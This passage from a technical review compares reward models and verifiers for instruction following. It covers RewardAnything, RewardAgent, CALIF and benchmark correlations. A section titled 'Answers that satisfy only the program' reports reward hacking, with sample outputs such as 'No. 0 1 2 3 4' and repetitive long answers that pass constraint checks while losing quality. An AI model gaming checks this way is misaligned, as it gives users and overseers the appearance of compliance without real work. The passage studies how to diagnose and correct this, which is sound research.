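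The researchers wrote 200 principles on the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, and reserved 50 of them for a test called RABench. Ten language models wrote answers intended to follow each principle. Four other models ranked the answers, an algorithm combined the parts of the rankings that the models agreed on, and two people checked each combined ranking. RABench contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The checkers agreed 89% of the time, but they accepted most of the rankings and so would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.57.

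RewardAnything learned to judge answers through reinforcement learning, with 85% of the reward for accuracy and 15% for correct formatting. The reward penalized confusing a very good answer with a poor one more than confusing two answers of similar quality. Ordinary preference labels don't record how much better one answer is than another. The RewardAnything paper reports that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles, while RewardAnything adapted well and also achieved leading results on a conventional benchmark when given a suitable principle.

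A principle such as "an answer that breaks an explicit instruction must rank below one that follows it" would specify how much compliance matters, but it would not help the judge detect the u in "out". RewardAgent's programs detect violations but rely on a fixed weight that may not suit the prompt, so the two methods could complement each other. Running RewardAnything on Precise IF with and without that principle would be a simple way to test how much the weight matters. A large improvement would suggest that the judge can already detect violations, although the principle might also make it read the answers more carefully.

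### Answers that satisfy only the program

A verifier function checks only its constraint, so the answer "No" passes the bread check. This is a minor problem when the verifier only helps to choose among ordinary answers, but it becomes serious when the verifier supplies the reward in training, because training pushes the language model towards whatever earns the reward.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the leading models it tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. It used Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, which tests models that write answers and is unrelated to Peng and colleagues' reward-model test of the same name. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation, which three language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average.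 When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.00 for quality.

The researchers then trained three language models on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five checkable constraints. They trained two of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, which made five setups in total. The table gives the averages over these setups. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers.

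| Reward used in training | Prompts with all constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Share of constraints met | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the programs alone raised compliance by 18 points and lowered quality in every setup. When an answer went from failing to passing, its quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of meeting them does not fully explain the loss. Quality fell most on prompts with constraints on individual words, where answers also became much shorter.

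Language-model judges often favor long answers, which could exaggerate the loss of quality, but length can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment with one of the models, a different reward produced answers that averaged 1,677 tokens, more than three times their original length, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF, the method in the table's last row, is an inexpensive attempt to prevent the damage. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how predictable an answer is from the request alone, without the constraint. A real explanation of why bread rises is fairly predictable from the question, while "No" is not. Let r be the share of constraints met and ℓ the average log-probability per token that the frozen model gives to the answer. The model's own earlier answers set two limits. Its answer to the request with the constraint sets the lower limit,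 and its answer to the request without the constraint sets the upper one. When the lower limit is below the upper one, as it normally should be, the reward is

r, if ℓ is below the lower limit

r + 0.1, if ℓ is between the limits and r is above 0

0, if ℓ is above the upper limit

For the bread prompt, "No" would probably earn 1.0 and a compliant explanation 1.1. This small difference can still guide training because the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. The upper limit exists because very predictable text can also be bad. The 1,677-token answers came from a version that simply rewarded predictability, and the model had learned to repeat itself.

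CALIF kept quality at its starting level but achieved less than half the gain in compliance. It also did better on three benchmarks that use rubrics, including AdvancedIF, where the criteria cover the substance of an answer as well as its form. Models trained with CALIF beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the programs alone did so in 14.

A judge that reads the whole answer can also protect quality. Yoon and colleagues replaced the predictability bonus with an equal bonus for answers that a judge scored above its average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 5.43 for quality and met all the constraints on 26.89% of prompts. With CALIF, it scored 5.23 and met them all on 29.78%. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation. Still, a model that judges constraints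 poorly can be useful for judging the rest of the answer if a program checks the constraints.

RewardAgent also divides the work this way. "No" and the plain bread answer both pass the constraint check, so ArmoRM's score determines which one ranks higher. But training could still produce answers that pass every check and get too high a score from ArmoRM.

### Choosing among several answers

In best-of-N sampling, a reliable check can make a large difference. Suppose a language model keeps a certain constraint in 30% of its answers. If the reward model's preferences have nothing to do with the constraint, the chosen answer complies 30% of the time, however many answers there are to choose from. A perfect check finds a compliant answer whenever one exists, which for four answers happens in

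1 − 0.7^4 = 76%

of cases, and for 32 answers in almost all of them. For a constraint that the model keeps only 2% of the time, 32 answers contain a compliant one in 48% of cases, and no judge can do better than that.

Peng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o each write 32 answers per prompt. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini chose better answers than ArmoRM did on IFEval, CELLO (another instruction-following test) and TriviaQA (a set of factual questions). Its choices improved further when the researchers used only the check relevant to each test. The IFEval result is the least surprising, because IFEval scores answers with programs very similar to the ones RewardAgent writes. IFEval also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so it could not have shown a drop in it.

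Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which tests instruction following. The researchers point out that IFEval results also correlate less with results on the other tests, so picking compliant answers seems to be a partly separate ability.

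Measurement error may also weaken any link between Precise IF and practical results. Among the 18 reward models in the main comparison by Malik and colleagues, Precise IF scores have a standard deviation of about four points. With 160 prompts, each score has a chance error of about the same size. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests because they share the same prompts. But scores that differ by little more than their error cannot predict anything very well.

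IF-RewardBench has more data and a wider range of scores than the older tests, and it predicted the quality of judges' choices better. Wen and colleagues measured this link with Somers' D, which, like Kendall's tau, depends on how many pairs of judges fall in the same order on benchmark score and on quality of choices. Fifteen judges form only 105 pairs, so a few judges could change the result noticeably.

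### Training with better scores

Benchmark scores are much less closely related to results in training. When Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, the lowest-scoring ones gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced language models of about the same quality. Reward models did much worse than expected from their scores if they were built on a different starting model, such as the Llama-based one mentioned earlier, or trained on prompts unlike those used in the experiment. These results are averages over nine tasks, so they don't show whether better judgment of constraints would improve instruction following in particular.

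The RewardAgent team tested this more directly by using the Llama version to choose training examples for Zephyr-7B, a language model that had not yet been trained on preferences. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. They then trained Zephyr on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

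In one experiment, the answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers per prompt from various language models. In the other, Zephyr generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. IFEval and CELLO scores are percentages, and MT-Bench scores for general chat range from 1 to 10.

| Source of the answers | Judge | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No preference training* | – | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
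| UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardAgent | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr itself | ArmoRM | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr itself | RewardAgent | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

The checks made almost no difference with UltraFeedback's answers, but with Zephyr's own answers they raised the IFEval score by 5.5 points and the CELLO score by 7.6. The exact gains are uncertain because each row appears to come from a single training run and IFEval has only 541 prompts, though both tests show the same pattern.

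This pattern fits the earlier point that, among answers from a mix of language models, the better-written answer is also more likely to follow the constraints. ArmoRM can then choose compliant answers without checking for compliance. When all the answers come from Zephyr, quality is a poorer guide to compliance, so the checks can help more. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments also differ in the number of answers per prompt. Adding the checks to Zephyr's own answers did not reduce chat quality, as measured by MT-Bench.

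Scoring each constraint separately also helped in training. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 using programs to check hard constraints and the classifier to judge soft ones, which raised its IFEval score from 61.7% to 71.7%. When the classifier judged both kinds, the score rose only to 67.5%. On COLLIE, whose constraints differ from those in training, the model scored 27.0% when trained with the programs and 20.1% when trained without them. The classifier was therefore a poor substitute for programs on constraints that programs could check, even though it had been trained specifically to judge constraints.

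The reward in these runs had no term for overall answer quality, yet writing quality did not collapse as it did when Yoon and colleagues trained on programs alone. On WritingBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 5.3 to 5.6, while a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.6 to 7.1. More than half of the constraints in the training data were soft ones, such as writing in a particular style, which an answer like "No" could hardly satisfy. Ren and colleagues also mixed in thousands of math and science problems with rewards for correct answers, which may have helped preserve the models' other abilities.
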